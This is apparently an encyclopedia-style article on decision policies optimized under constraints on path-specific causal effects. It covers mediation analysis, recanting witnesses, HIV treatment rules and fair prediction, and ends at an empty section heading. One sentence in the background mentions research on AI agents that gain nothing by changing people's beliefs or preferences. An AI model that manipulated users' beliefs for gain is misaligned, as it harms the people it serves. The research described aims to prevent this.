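# Optimizing decision policies subject to constraints on path-specific effects

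## Background: effects along paths and decision rules under constraint

A decision policy is a rule that maps what a decision maker knows about a case to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Its value is the average outcome expected from following it. The usual aim in medicine, economics and machine learning is to find the policy with the highest value. But an action can improve an outcome in several ways, and the decision maker may have reason to avoid some of them. A drug may work both through its chemistry and because patients find it easy to keep taking. A score for job applicants may reflect both their skills and their sex. Optimizing a policy subject to constraints on path-specific effects means looking for the policy with the highest value among those whose effect along the unwanted causal paths is zero or below a limit.

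The idea rests on mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that divides a cause's effect among the paths that carry it. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined this division in terms of counterfactuals in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended it to arbitrary sets of paths in 2001. Around 2017 researchers began to build decision rules on this work, first for choosing treatments and soon after for making fair decisions. Since 2022 researchers have used a related idea in work aimed at AI agents that gain nothing by changing people's beliefs or preferences.

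### Graphs, mediators and nested counterfactuals

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly, with no loops. The simplest graph for mediation has three nodes: an action A, an outcome Y, and a mediator M through which A affects Y. The two paths from A to Y are A → Y and A → M → Y.

In the invented example used throughout, a service shows each user one of three messages, which are the actions 0, 1 and 2. Action 0 is the baseline against which effects are measured. M is 1 if the message persuades the user and 0 otherwise. Y is a score for how well things turn out in the designer's judgment.

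| Action | Chance that M = 1 | Expected Y when M = 0 | Expected Y when M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

Persuasion is worth 4 points whatever the message. Message 1 persuades far more people than the baseline does, and message 2 persuades exactly as many.

The potential outcome Y(a) is the value Y would take for a given user if the action were a, and M(a) is the value the mediator M would take. Each user has a Y(0), a Y(1) and a Y(2), but we observe only one of them. Averaging the outcome over M gives the value of always taking a given action, which is 1.8 for action 0, 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 for action 1, and 2.6 for action 2.

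Separating the paths requires the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')), which is the outcome if the action were a but the mediator took the value it would have had under a'. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a user who sees message 1 but has the state of mind that message 0 would have produced. When a and a' are the same, this reduces to the ordinary Y(a).

The service has no way to show a user message 1 and have it persuade as message 0 would. But some actions have parts that can be delivered separately. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018) gives the example of smoking, which exposes people to both nicotine and smoke. A nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke, and smoking a plant other than tobacco delivers smoke without nicotine. When the parts can be separated like this, a nested counterfactual describes an experiment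 that someone could run.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used nested counterfactuals to define effects along each route without assuming that causes simply add up. With action 0 as the baseline, the two definitions are:

Direct effect of a = E[Y(a, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Indirect effect of a = E[Y(0, M(a))] − E[Y(0)]

E is the average over the population. For the direct effect, the action changes to action a and the mediator keeps the value it would have under the baseline. For the indirect effect, the action stays at the baseline and the mediator takes the value it would have under action a. In the example, message 1 with baseline persuasion yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, so the direct effect of message 1 is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0. The baseline message with the persuasion of message 1 yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, so the indirect effect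 of message 1, through M, is 3.8 − 1.8 = 2.0. Message 2 has a direct effect of 0.8 and an indirect effect of zero.

Pearl called these effects "natural" to distinguish them from the controlled direct effect, which is defined by holding the mediator at the same level for everyone. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects their recovery. A manufacturer that hopes to eliminate the headaches wants to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The controlled direct effect doesn't answer this question because it assumes that everyone takes the same dose of aspirin.

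For both messages the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect (for message 1, 1.0 + 2.0 = 4.8 − 1.8), because persuasion adds the same 4 points in every case. The effects don't always sum this way. Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whom the treatment helps only in the presence of aspirin. Changing the treatment alone or the aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works through the interaction between the two. A limit on the indirect effect as defined above therefore misses benefits that need the mediator and the action together. Measuring the indirect effect with the action already switched on, as E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(0))], includes them. The two definitions agree in the three-message example, but in general the designer has to choose between them.

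With more than one mediator there are more than two routes, and one can ask for the effect along any selection of them. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when a cause changes along the chosen paths only and keeps its baseline value along all others. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* puts this in terms of "active" and "baseline" values. Take a graph in which A affects M, W and Y, M affects W and Y, and W affects Y. For the path A → W → Y alone, *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines the effect as

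E[Y(a', W(M(a'), a), M(a'))] − E[Y(a')]

where a is the active value and a' the baseline. The active value appears once, in the place where A enters W directly. Everywhere else the action behaves as though nobody had changed it.

### Computing the split from data

A causal quantity is identified if one can compute it from the distribution of the available data under the stated causal assumptions. With one mediator, and with X standing for the background characteristics that the researcher has measured, the formula is

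E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, x] · P(m | a', x) · P(x), summed over all m and x.

This formula takes the average outcome among people who received a and had mediator value m, weights it by how often m occurs among people who received a', and sums over m. The figure of 2.8 above is this sum for an example with no X.

Among people with the same X, the nested average equals a sum over m of E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] times the probability that M(a') = m. We can drop the condition M(a') = m from the expectation if we assume that the outcome a person would have under a and m is independent of the mediator value they would have under a'. This assumption is called cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to two incompatible versions of the person's life. Only ordinary averages then remain, and we can replace them with averages from the data if there are no hidden common causes.

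Written out, the assumptions are these.

- Consistency: a person who received action a shows the outcome Y(a) and the mediator M(a).
- Positivity: within each group alike in X, every action occurs, and so does every relevant mediator value under every action.
- No hidden common causes, once one accounts for X, of action and mediator, of action and outcome, or of mediator and outcome.
- Cross-world independence given X, which fails as a rule if the action affects some common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

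Authors group these assumptions differently. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists cross-world independence separately, alongside positivity and "sequential ignorability". Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, include it in sequential ignorability, which in their usage also covers the absence of hidden common causes.

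A randomized trial of the action identifies its total effect, but not necessarily its effects along particular paths. If the service assigns messages at random, the average score in each group is E[Y(a)], and the difference between groups is the total effect. The trial also shows how many people each message persuades. But persuasion itself is not randomized, so the users whom message 1 persuaded may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their scores.

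The three-message table shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose that users differ in some hidden enthusiasm, and that being persuaded has no effect on anyone's score. Any of the messages persuades the keenest 20 percent, only message 1 persuades the middle 50 percent, and nothing persuades the remaining 30 percent. Under actions 0, 1 and 2, the keenest score 5, 6 and 5.8, the middle group 1, 6 and 1.8, and the rest 1, 2 and 1.8. A trial in this population produces the same table in every cell, but the effect of message 1 through M is now zero and its direct effect is 3.0. A designer who forbids any gain through persuasion should therefore reject message 1 in the original story and accept it in this one, yet no trial of the messages, however large, would show which story is true.

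Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain this algebraically in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*. If the mediator and outcome share a hidden cause U, it drops out of the formula for Y(a) because every factor contains the same action. U remains in the formula for Y(a, M(a')) because one factor contains a and another contains a'. Measuring the common causes addresses this problem. In a trial of job-search workshops, which the researchers expected to relieve depression partly by getting people back into work, this meant adjusting for participants' initial level of depression. Randomizing the mediator as well would remove confounding by hidden enthusiasm, but Pearl showed that cross-world independence would still need justification from outside the experiment.

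In *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues study how to find the action with the highest E[Y(a, M(0))] in as few trials as possible. They tested their method on about three million ad impressions from the iPinYou dataset, with ten ads as the actions, clicks as the outcome and the visibility of the ad's slot as the mediator. The ad with the highest click rate had appeared in the top slot 23.7 percent of the time. When they held slot visibility to its baseline distribution, a different ad came first, one that had appeared in the top slot only 9.9 percent of the time. The reversal is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that slot and clicks have no unmeasured common cause, such as the kind of website. Shrivastava and colleagues impose that assumption and state that observed data alone cannot test it.

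### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects remain out of reach even with every variable measured and every experiment on them allowed. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the pattern responsible. Its smallest instance is a graph with one extra variable R, which affects the outcome both directly and through M:

```
A → R → M → Y
    └───────↑
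```

Let R be the attention a user gives to the message. Attention makes persuasion more likely and also affects the outcome directly. Suppose the designer wants only the effect along A → R → M → Y. The nested counterfactual is then Y(R(0), M(R(1))), where R takes its value under message 0 along R → Y and its value under message 1 along R → M. R is a recanting witness, a variable that would have to respond to two different values of the cause at once. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that the name comes from how such a variable "changes the story" between one path and the next.

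A path-specific effect is the effect on Y of changing the cause A along only some paths, called marked paths here. If a marked path runs from A through another variable R to Y, and an unmarked path also runs from R to Y, then R is a recanting witness and no set of experiments can identify the effect. If the graph has no recanting witness and no two of its variables share a hidden cause, experiments can identify the effect.

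Avin and colleagues proved the negative half of the result by building two models that give the same outcomes in every experiment but different values for the effect. Suppose there are three equally common types of people. In the first model, their values of R under actions 0 and 1 are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0). In the second, they are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). In both models, two thirds of people have R = 1 under action 0 and one third under action 1, so no experiment can distinguish the models. Let M equal R, and let Y be 1 if R is 1, M is 1, or a fair coin lands heads. The effect of action 1 along A → R → M → Y is then 1/6 in the first model and zero in the second.

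A small change in which path is switched off can determine whether an effect is identifiable. In their medical example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Pneumonia, unlike headaches, also affects survival directly. The effect of AZT on survival can be identified with the painkiller path switched off, but not with the antibiotic path switched off, because pneumonia would then have to respond to AZT on its direct path to survival but not on the path through antibiotics.

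The problem commonly arises when the action affects a variable that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with such a variable, Z, and four paths from the action A to the outcome Y. Under the standard assumptions, the effects along A → Y and A → M → Y are identified, but those along A → Z → Y and A → Z → M → Y are not. The total effect through the mediator M, which combines an identified path with an unidentified one, is also not identified. For the three messages, if attention directly affects the outcome, measuring it is not enough to identify the effect through persuasion.

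One option is to replace the original effect with an interventional effect, as Dolmatov and colleagues do. This effect is defined by giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from those of similar people under a given action, instead of the value that person would have had. Ordinary data can identify interventional effects even when Z is present. However, they describe a population in which mediator values have been shuffled, so they may not be an acceptable substitute for a designer who cares about what a message does to a particular user's own mind. The alternative is to keep the original effect and work with bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and assumptions.

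### The constrained problem and its two forms

Write π for a policy, V(π) for its value and F(π) for its effect along the forbidden paths, those whose effect the designer wants to be zero or limited. The problem is then

maximize V(π) subject to F(π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If harm in either direction matters, one adds a lower limit too. This differs from a more familiar kind of constraint, in which the designer limits how often something bad happens. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026), for instance, deals with maximizing a primary outcome while controlling an adverse event. A limit of that sort on the three messages would cap the number of persuaded users. A path constraint caps what the policy gains from persuading them, and a message that changed many minds to no effect on the outcome would satisfy it.

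The problem takes two forms, which differ in what the cause is. In fairness problems, the cause is a protected attribute such as race or sex, and the forbidden path runs from the attribute to the decision or to the outcome. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, use the example of a child-abuse hotline, where screeners decide whether to send a caseworker. Here S is the family's race, A is the decision, and M is behaviour and circumstances that predict abuse. A direct effect of race on the decision, S → A, is plainly impermissible. An effect along S → M → A may be acceptable if the features in M really bear on the child's safety. Where the outcome Y is the separation of a child from its family, they would arguably forbid both S → Y and S → A → Y. The forbidden effect on the decision is E[A(s, M(s'))] − E[A(s')], the change in the chance of a visit if race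 were switched from s' to s along the direct path only. They require each forbidden effect to lie between a lower and an upper tolerance, and consider zero for both the most relevant choice in practice. They leave the choice of which paths to forbid to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists and the public.

In the other form, the decision itself is the cause, and the forbidden path runs from the decision through a mediator to the outcome. The three messages are an example, and so is HIV treatment, where a drug acts on the virus both chemically and through adherence, meaning whether patients keep taking it. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser look for the rule that would do best if adherence stayed as it would be under a reference drug. Strictly, this is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effect along permitted paths and does not limit effects along the others.

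Both forms use the same mathematics of nested counterfactuals, but they differ in where the policy sits on the forbidden path. A screening policy cannot change a family's race, but it can change how strongly decisions respond to race. It therefore sits in the middle of the path, and some of the path (how race affects outcomes by other routes) may be outside the policymaker's control. When the decision is the cause, the policy sits at the start of the path and can always avoid the forbidden effect by taking the baseline action. The effect then depends heavily on which action is chosen as the baseline. If the designer of the three messages had chosen action 1 as the baseline, message 1 would by definition have no effect through persuasion.

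### The three messages under a constraint

With no constraint, action 1 wins at 4.8 against 2.6 and 1.8. Of its advantage of 3.0 over the baseline, 2.0 comes through persuasion.

At ε = 0, the constraint allows no gain through M. Any use of action 1 violates it. Actions 0 and 2 both satisfy it, and action 2 has the higher value, so the designer chooses action 2 and gives up 2.2 points, from 4.8 to 2.6. A path-specific objective would instead favor action 1, which scores 2.8 against 2.6 for action 2 when persuasion is held at its baseline level. A system with that objective would ignore the forbidden gain when scoring actions, but would still show message 1 and persuade 70 percent of its users.

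At ε = 0.5, the best policy randomizes between action 1 and action 2, which is the best action that adds nothing to the forbidden effect. If the policy takes action 1 with probability p, its forbidden effect is 2.0 × p, which reaches the limit at p = 0.25. The value is then 0.25 × 4.8 + 0.75 × 2.6 = 3.15. Raising ε increases the value by 1.1 per unit until ε reaches 2. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is used to solve larger problems.

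The limit of 0.5 holds for the average over all users, but for the quarter who see message 1, the average effect through persuasion is 2.0, four times the limit. An average can also conceal harm to some people when persuasion helps others, so *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) considers a limit on the share of individuals whom an action harms through the mediator.

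## 2017 onward: treatment rules that leave out the effect through one path

HIV treatment was the first motivation for building policies on path-specific effects. Patients take the drugs for years, and a drug with a strong chemical effect may be hard to keep taking. In 2017, Miles and colleagues estimated how much of the drugs' effect on patients in Nigeria ran through adherence. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) then addresses which drug each patient should get if only the chemical effect counts.

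### The goal, and when data can identify it

Write a' for the reference treatment, which is the baseline action here, and f(X) for the treatment that a rule f gives to a patient with background characteristics X. The path policy is the rule that maximizes

E[Y(f(X), M(a'))].

Here M is adherence, which stays at its reference level. An overall policy instead maximizes E[Y(f(X), M(f(X)))], where adherence takes the level the chosen drug produces. For a single mediator, the earlier assumptions and formula also give the value of the path policy, with f(x) in place of a.

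Tailoring treatment to X makes path-specific effects harder to identify. Suppose X is a blood test that reflects two unrelated hidden traits, one affecting adherence and the other affecting the disease. Because the traits are unrelated across the whole population, a researcher can compute the average path-specific effect of giving everyone the same drug. Among patients with the same test result, however, the traits are related, because if one trait doesn't explain a high result, the other probably does. Adherence and outcome are then confounded within each of these groups, and a tailored rule depends on the effect within each group. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* has an example with this structure, in which the effect becomes identifiable again if the rule ignores X.

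HIV care also involves more than one decision, since doctors review the drug after some months. Nabi and colleagues set adherence in each period to what the reference drugs would produce, except that adherence in the second period may still respond to the patient's health at the end of the first. If a stronger drug improves a patient's health and the patient then takes later doses more faithfully, the gain counts as permitted. Their assumptions allow hidden causes that affect a patient's health at several points in time, but not hidden causes that affect both adherence and health.

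### Learning the rule from data

With two decisions, working backwards is easiest. One first finds the best second treatment for every possible history, then the best first treatment, assuming the second will be chosen well. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* treats each step as a classification problem. The classifier predicts the better treatment from the patient's history, and each mistake is weighted by how much it worsens the expected outcome. In a simulation with two decision points, the second decision was easy to learn because the classifier could use everything recorded up to then. The first was harder, and more flexible classifiers did worse on it.

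Nabi and colleagues adapt a more common method, Q-learning, which replaces the classifier with a chain of regressions. Ordinary Q-learning regresses the final outcome on the second treatment and the history before it. It then takes the best predicted outcome for each patient and regresses that on the first treatment and the baseline characteristics. Used as it stands, this method would find an overall policy, because the outcomes in the data reflect the adherence that each drug really produced. Nabi and colleagues therefore weight each patient by

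P(M | a', H) / P(M | A, H),

where H is the patient's history and A the treatment received. Patients whose adherence is typical of the reference drug count for more, and patients whose adherence is unusual under it count for less. The regressions then describe a population that adheres as if everyone were on the reference drug.

In the example with three messages, message 1 persuades 70 percent of its users, who score 6 on average, and the other 30 percent score 2. The baseline message persuades 20 percent. Each persuaded user of message 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and each unpersuaded user a weight of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.29 × 6 + 0.3 × 2.67 × 2 = 2.8, which is the value of message 1 with persuasion at its baseline level. The estimates are reliable only if the regressions and the mediator model used to compute the weights are both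 right. They also become unstable when a level of adherence is common under the reference drug but rare under another, because a few patients then get very large weights.

Another approach, value search, starts from a short list of simple rules, estimates the path value of each and keeps the best. For a single decision, Nabi and colleagues estimate the value of a rule f by averaging the following sum over all patients:

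```
  [A = f(X)] / P(f(X) | X) × P(M | a', X) / P(M | f(X), X) × (Y − μ(M, X))
+ [A = a'] / P(a' | X) × (μ(M, X) − μ̄(X))
+ μ̄(X)
```

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The function μ(M, X) is the predicted outcome under f's treatment given the mediator and X, and μ̄(X) is its average over the mediator values expected under a'. The last line is therefore an uncorrected prediction of the path value. The first line corrects errors in the outcome model, using patients who received the treatment f would give them. The second corrects errors in the mediator model, using patients on the reference treatment.

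The formula needs models of the treatment patients receive, the mediator and the outcome, and the estimate converges to the true value if any two of the three are right. If the outcome and mediator models are right, for instance, both corrections average to zero even if the treatment model is wrong. A hidden common cause of adherence and outcome can still bias the estimate.

### HIV patients in Nigeria

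Nabi and colleagues applied these methods to data on more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria who were new to treatment. The patients started on one of five standard drug combinations and had follow-up visits every six months for at least a year. The outcome is the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function for which higher is better. The main analysis holds two mediators, adherence and toxicity, at reference. Adherence counts as good if the patient had a supply of drugs on at least 95 percent of days, and three laboratory tests indicate toxicity.

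The table gives the estimated average outcome under each kind of policy, with 95 percent intervals. The first two methods cover two decisions and the outcome after a year, when the observed average was 5.64. The last two cover only the first decision and the outcome after six months, when the observed average was 5.54. The g-formula method puts fitted models into the formula for the value. G-estimation directly models the difference between each treatment and the reference.

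| Method | Path policy, adherence and toxicity at reference | Path policy, adherence alone at reference | Overall policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.78 (5.65 to 6.92) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 7.00 (4.82 to 7.19) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.44 to 5.60) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

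Nabi and colleagues conclude that policies aimed at the direct effect appear to have better outcomes than overall policies, but the table only weakly supports this. In the Q-learning row, the intervals for the main path policy and the overall policy overlap from 6.10 to 7.12, and G-estimation reverses the order of the two estimates. The overlap doesn't prove that the policies are equal, since both estimates come from the same patients and their errors may be correlated. Testing whether they differ would require an interval for the difference, which Nabi and colleagues do not report. Most of the apparent advantage also disappears when only adherence is held at reference, where the g-formula estimates are 6.78 for the path policy and 6.79 for the overall policy.

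The comparison with the observed average looks firmer, because every interval in the main two-decision analysis lies above 5.64, but the models are probably extrapolating beyond the data. A log count of 7.34 corresponds to about 1,540 cells per cubic millimetre, compared with 281 for the observed average and a normal range of 500 to 1,500. A better choice among standard drugs seems unlikely to lift a typical patient above the normal range within a year. The intervals also omit a correction they may need when small changes in the data switch the preferred treatment.

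For value search, Nabi and colleagues sorted the five drug combinations into two groups and considered rules that give the first group to patients whose CD4 count is below a threshold. The best threshold was 550 for the path policy and 250 for the overall policy, so patients with counts between those two would get different drugs under the two policies. The policies' estimated values, 5.58 and 5.56, are almost the same.

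### What it takes to reach the path value

Nabi and colleagues attribute the higher path values to a pattern described by Miles and colleagues, that the more effective drugs are sometimes harder to take. Choosing an overall policy means weighing a drug's chemical strength against adherence, while a path policy leaves out the effect through adherence. Because adherence still affects patients' outcomes, a clinic can't count on getting the path value in practice.

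Suppose a strong drug is worth 10 points to patients who take it, but only half of them do. A weak drug is worth 6 points, and 90 percent take it. Under the reference drug, 80 percent would adhere. At that rate, the strong drug would average 8 points and the weak one 4.8, so the path policy prescribes the strong drug. But because only half of patients actually take it, they average 5 points, compared with 5.4 on the weak drug. When adherence depends on the drug prescribed, a path policy can at most match the average outcome of the best overall policy chosen from the same set of rules.

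*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* recommends the method for settings where adherence "can be controlled to a reference level". This is hard to do, because supervising every dose would push adherence towards 100 percent rather than towards the level each patient would have reached on the reference drug. Toxicity is even harder to control, because no clinic can give a patient one drug with the side effects of another. The 7.34 in the Nigerian study therefore applies to conditions that doctors have no obvious way to create, although the policy behind it may still help researchers see which drugs work best chemically for which patients.

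### People harmed through a mediator

A treatment can also help people overall while harming some of them through one path. Rudolph and Díaz (2021), in *When the ends don't justify the means*, developed a way to find those people. They applied it to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered some families in public housing a voucher towards private rent. They analysed data on about 2,100 boys in Boston, Chicago, New York and Los Angeles, who were followed for 10 to 15 years. The outcome is whether a boy, by then an adolescent, had drunk alcohol in the past month. The mediators describe his schools, his neighbourhoods and how often he changed either.

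A voucher affects whether a family moves, and moving can affect both the mediators and drinking. Moving is thus a recanting witness, so Rudolph and Díaz use interventional effects. For boys with characteristics V, the indirect effect is

B(V) = E[Y(1, G₁) − Y(1, G₀) | V],

where G₁ is a random draw from the mediator values that similar boys would have with the voucher and G₀ a draw from those they would have without it. Since Y is drinking, a positive B(V) means harm. To estimate it, Rudolph and Díaz compute a number for each boy that is noisy on its own but equals B(V) on average among boys with the same V. A combination of machine-learning methods then predicts this number from the boys' characteristics, and the procedure flags every boy whose prediction is above zero.

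Giving every family the voucher lowered the estimated risk of drinking by 6.8 percentage points overall, although the path through schools and neighbourhoods raised it by 4.3 points. If the flagged boys' families had not received the voucher, the increase through that path would have fallen to 0.04 points and the total benefit to 2.2 points. All the 95 percent intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect of any kind.

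If the point estimates are right, withholding the voucher from the flagged boys removes the harm through the mediators but also about two thirds of the benefit. The lost 4.6 points come entirely from the flagged boys, since nothing changes for the others. On average, then, the flagged boys would have been less likely to drink with the voucher than without it, despite the harmful path.

Rudolph and Díaz give a reason someone might still object to that path. Boys who moved to better-ranked schools may have met more suspensions, discrimination and isolation there, and an increase in drinking could be a sign of such treatment. Even so, they describe the flagged group as a finding and warn against using it as a treatment rule, because a real decision would also have to weigh direct effects, costs and ethics. A simplified version of the procedure, meant to make the result readable, clears only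 boys whose parent finished high school and who are not white, Black or Hispanic. Used as a rule, it would allocate housing aid by race and parental education, the kind of dependence that fairness constraints are designed to limit.

### Bayesian methods from 2026

Many treatments work through several mediators, and a designer may want to leave out the effect through only one. Dolmatov and colleagues define a rule that holds that mediator at its reference distribution while the treatment acts normally through the rest. They estimate the rule with either a partly linear model or a method that replaces the mediators' distribution with a small set of representative points. They repeatedly reweight the data at random to get a range of plausible rules.

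They tested the path-specific rule on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each. The two methods reached average outcomes of 10.13 and 10.15, compared with 10.17 for the best possible rule and 9.10 for random treatment. The models had the right form. The rule also assumes that, among patients with the same X, the effect along the permitted paths does not depend on the value the excluded mediator would take under the reference treatment, and the simulated data satisfied this assumption. Dolmatov and colleagues note that this often requires the excluded mediator to be unrelated to the others. The HIV example would probably not meet that requirement if adherence were excluded and toxicity permitted, because toxicity is one reason patients stop taking their drugs.

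Dolmatov and colleagues' application to real data, covering 311,474 kidney transplants, uses the total effect and doesn't test the path-specific rule. They compare kidneys from donors with and without hepatitis C, with organ rejection as the mediator, and find a negligible effect on survival through rejection. The interval for the total effect includes zero for 31 percent of patients, yet only 3.63 percent had received a kidney from an infected donor. They infer that more patients could have received such kidneys without loss. The intervals don't establish this, because an interval that includes zero may also include harmful effects.

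Their framework also lets the designer subtract a penalty that depends on the mediators. In the three-message example, a penalty of 4 points per persuaded user exactly cancels what persuasion adds. The scores become 1.0 for the baseline, 2.0 for message 1 and 1.8 for message 2, so message 1 leads by 0.2 points, as it does under the path-specific objective. Once the penalty exceeds 4.4 points, message 2 scores highest. Depending on its size, a penalty can therefore make a designer indifferent or averse to a mediator.

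Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, don't search for a rule at all. They take an existing rule d and a reference rule r, and split the difference in value between them:

V(d) − V(r) = (E[Y(d, M(r))] − V(r)) + (V(d) − E[Y(d, M(r))]).

The first part is the direct contribution, and the second runs through the mediator. They estimate both with large collections of small decision trees. In simulations with 400 to 1,200 people, where the mediated share ranged from none to all, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 95 to 99 percent of runs.

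They then applied the method to TRIUMPH, a trial of 140 patients with treatment-resistant high blood pressure. The rule d gives an intensive diet and exercise programme to patients with an above-average combined score for inflammation, poor fitness and high blood pressure, and r gives everyone standard advice. Depending on the mediator analysed, d raised scores on a test of executive function by 3.7 to 4.5 points. Aerobic fitness accounted for 7.0 percent of the gain, oxygen supply to the brain for 3.5 percent and sleep quality for 2.3 percent. The interval for each mediated effect included zero.

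If r is the baseline action, the mediated part of this split is the quantity that a path constraint limits, measured with the action already taken. A designer could use the method to check whether a finished rule stays within the limit. But with samples as small as TRIUMPH's, a low estimate would not show that the forbidden effect is near zero.

### Leaving out, withholding and capping

The methods so far deal with two problems, leaving a path out of the goal and finding the people whom the path harms. A third problem is capping the effect along the path, and the three can lead to very different policies. The running example shows this if we remove message 2 and split users into two equal groups that the service can tell apart. Persuasion adds 4 points in the first group, as before, but subtracts 1 point in the second. Message 1 then has a direct effect of 1.0 in both groups, and an effect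 through persuasion of 2.0 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Overall, it helps both groups, by 3.0 and 0.5 points.

| Problem | Who sees message 1 | Average effect through persuasion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave persuasion out of the goal | Everyone | 0.75 | 3.05 |
| Withhold message 1 from those harmed through persuasion | The first group | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Cap the average effect through persuasion at zero | A quarter of the first group and all of the second | 0 | 1.925 |

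A designer who leaves persuasion out of the goal sees the same direct benefit in both groups, and so shows message 1 to everyone. Withholding it from the second group prevents the harm there, but those users miss the 0.5 points they would have gained overall. Withholding it also raises the average effect through persuasion, because only the gains remain.

The cap reverses the choice between the groups. Everyone in the second group sees message 1, because their losses through persuasion offset the first group's gains when the total is compared with the cap. To prevent this, the designer would have to forbid both gains and losses through persuasion within each group. Nobody would then see message 1, and the value would fall to the baseline's 1.3.

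## 2018 to 2022: fair policies learned under path constraints

The fairness version of the problem goes back to *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, where Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of a protected attribute on an outcome along impermissible paths. Which paths are impermissible depends on the setting. For example, a fitness test that more men than women pass may be a fair basis for hiring construction workers, but hardly for accountants.

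Nabi and Shpitser prefer a causal definition because comparing rates between groups can mislead. They imagine a pool of job seekers, half of them men, in which 99 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women have a criminal conviction. An employer hires 6 percent of men with a conviction and 20 percent of men without one. For women, the figures are 1 and 5 percent. Overall, the employer hires 5.95 percent of people with a conviction and 5.15 percent of people without one, so the employer does not seem to discriminate against people with convictions. But if convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of people with one and 12.5 percent of people without one. The overall rates don't show this difference because almost everyone with a conviction is a man, and the employer prefers men.

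Often only part of an attribute's effect is objectionable. In 1996 an American appeals court said the central question in discrimination cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and nothing else had changed. Nabi and Shpitser point out that this is a nested counterfactual, in which the person's race changes but their qualifications do not.

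### The closest fair world

To remove the forbidden effect, Nabi and Shpitser replace the distribution p that produced the data with a "fair world" p*. This is the distribution closest to p in which the forbidden effects are zero or within tolerance. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) · log[p(z) / q(z)], summed over all possible records z.

The divergence is zero if q equals p, and it grows as q makes the records that are common in p less likely. With a finite dataset, minimizing it is equivalent to fitting a model by maximum likelihood subject to the path constraint.

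Suppose a firm hires 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally qualified group of the same size. If the designer tolerates no gap between the hiring rates, the firm hires 50 percent of each group in the closest fair world. If the designer tolerates a gap of 10 points, the rates become 55 and 45 percent. If the first group makes up three quarters of applicants and no gap is allowed, both rates become 55 percent. How far each rate moves depends on the relative sizes of the groups, regardless of which group the firm had been treating properly.

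When the firm uses the model, new applicants come from the unfair world, so a guarantee about people drawn from p* does not apply to them. Nabi and Shpitser therefore separate the features whose distribution is the same in both worlds from those whose distribution the constraint has altered. For a new applicant, the model uses the real values of the unaltered features and averages over the values that the altered ones might take in the fair world, deliberately discarding information. Altering more of the model keeps the fair world closer to the data but leaves fewer features whose real values it can use.

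They tried the approach on data about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. They predicted who would reoffend within two years, treating the path through prior convictions as permitted. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Restricting this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0 percent.

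Accuracy fell more in a dataset on income, where both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status were forbidden. The ratio was 3.16 without the constraint, and constraining it reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Dropping sex from the model did not reduce accuracy, but it left the path through marital status open. All these accuracy figures compare predictions with outcomes in the unfair world, so a model of a different world should be expected to lose some accuracy.

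### Two biases at the child-abuse hotline

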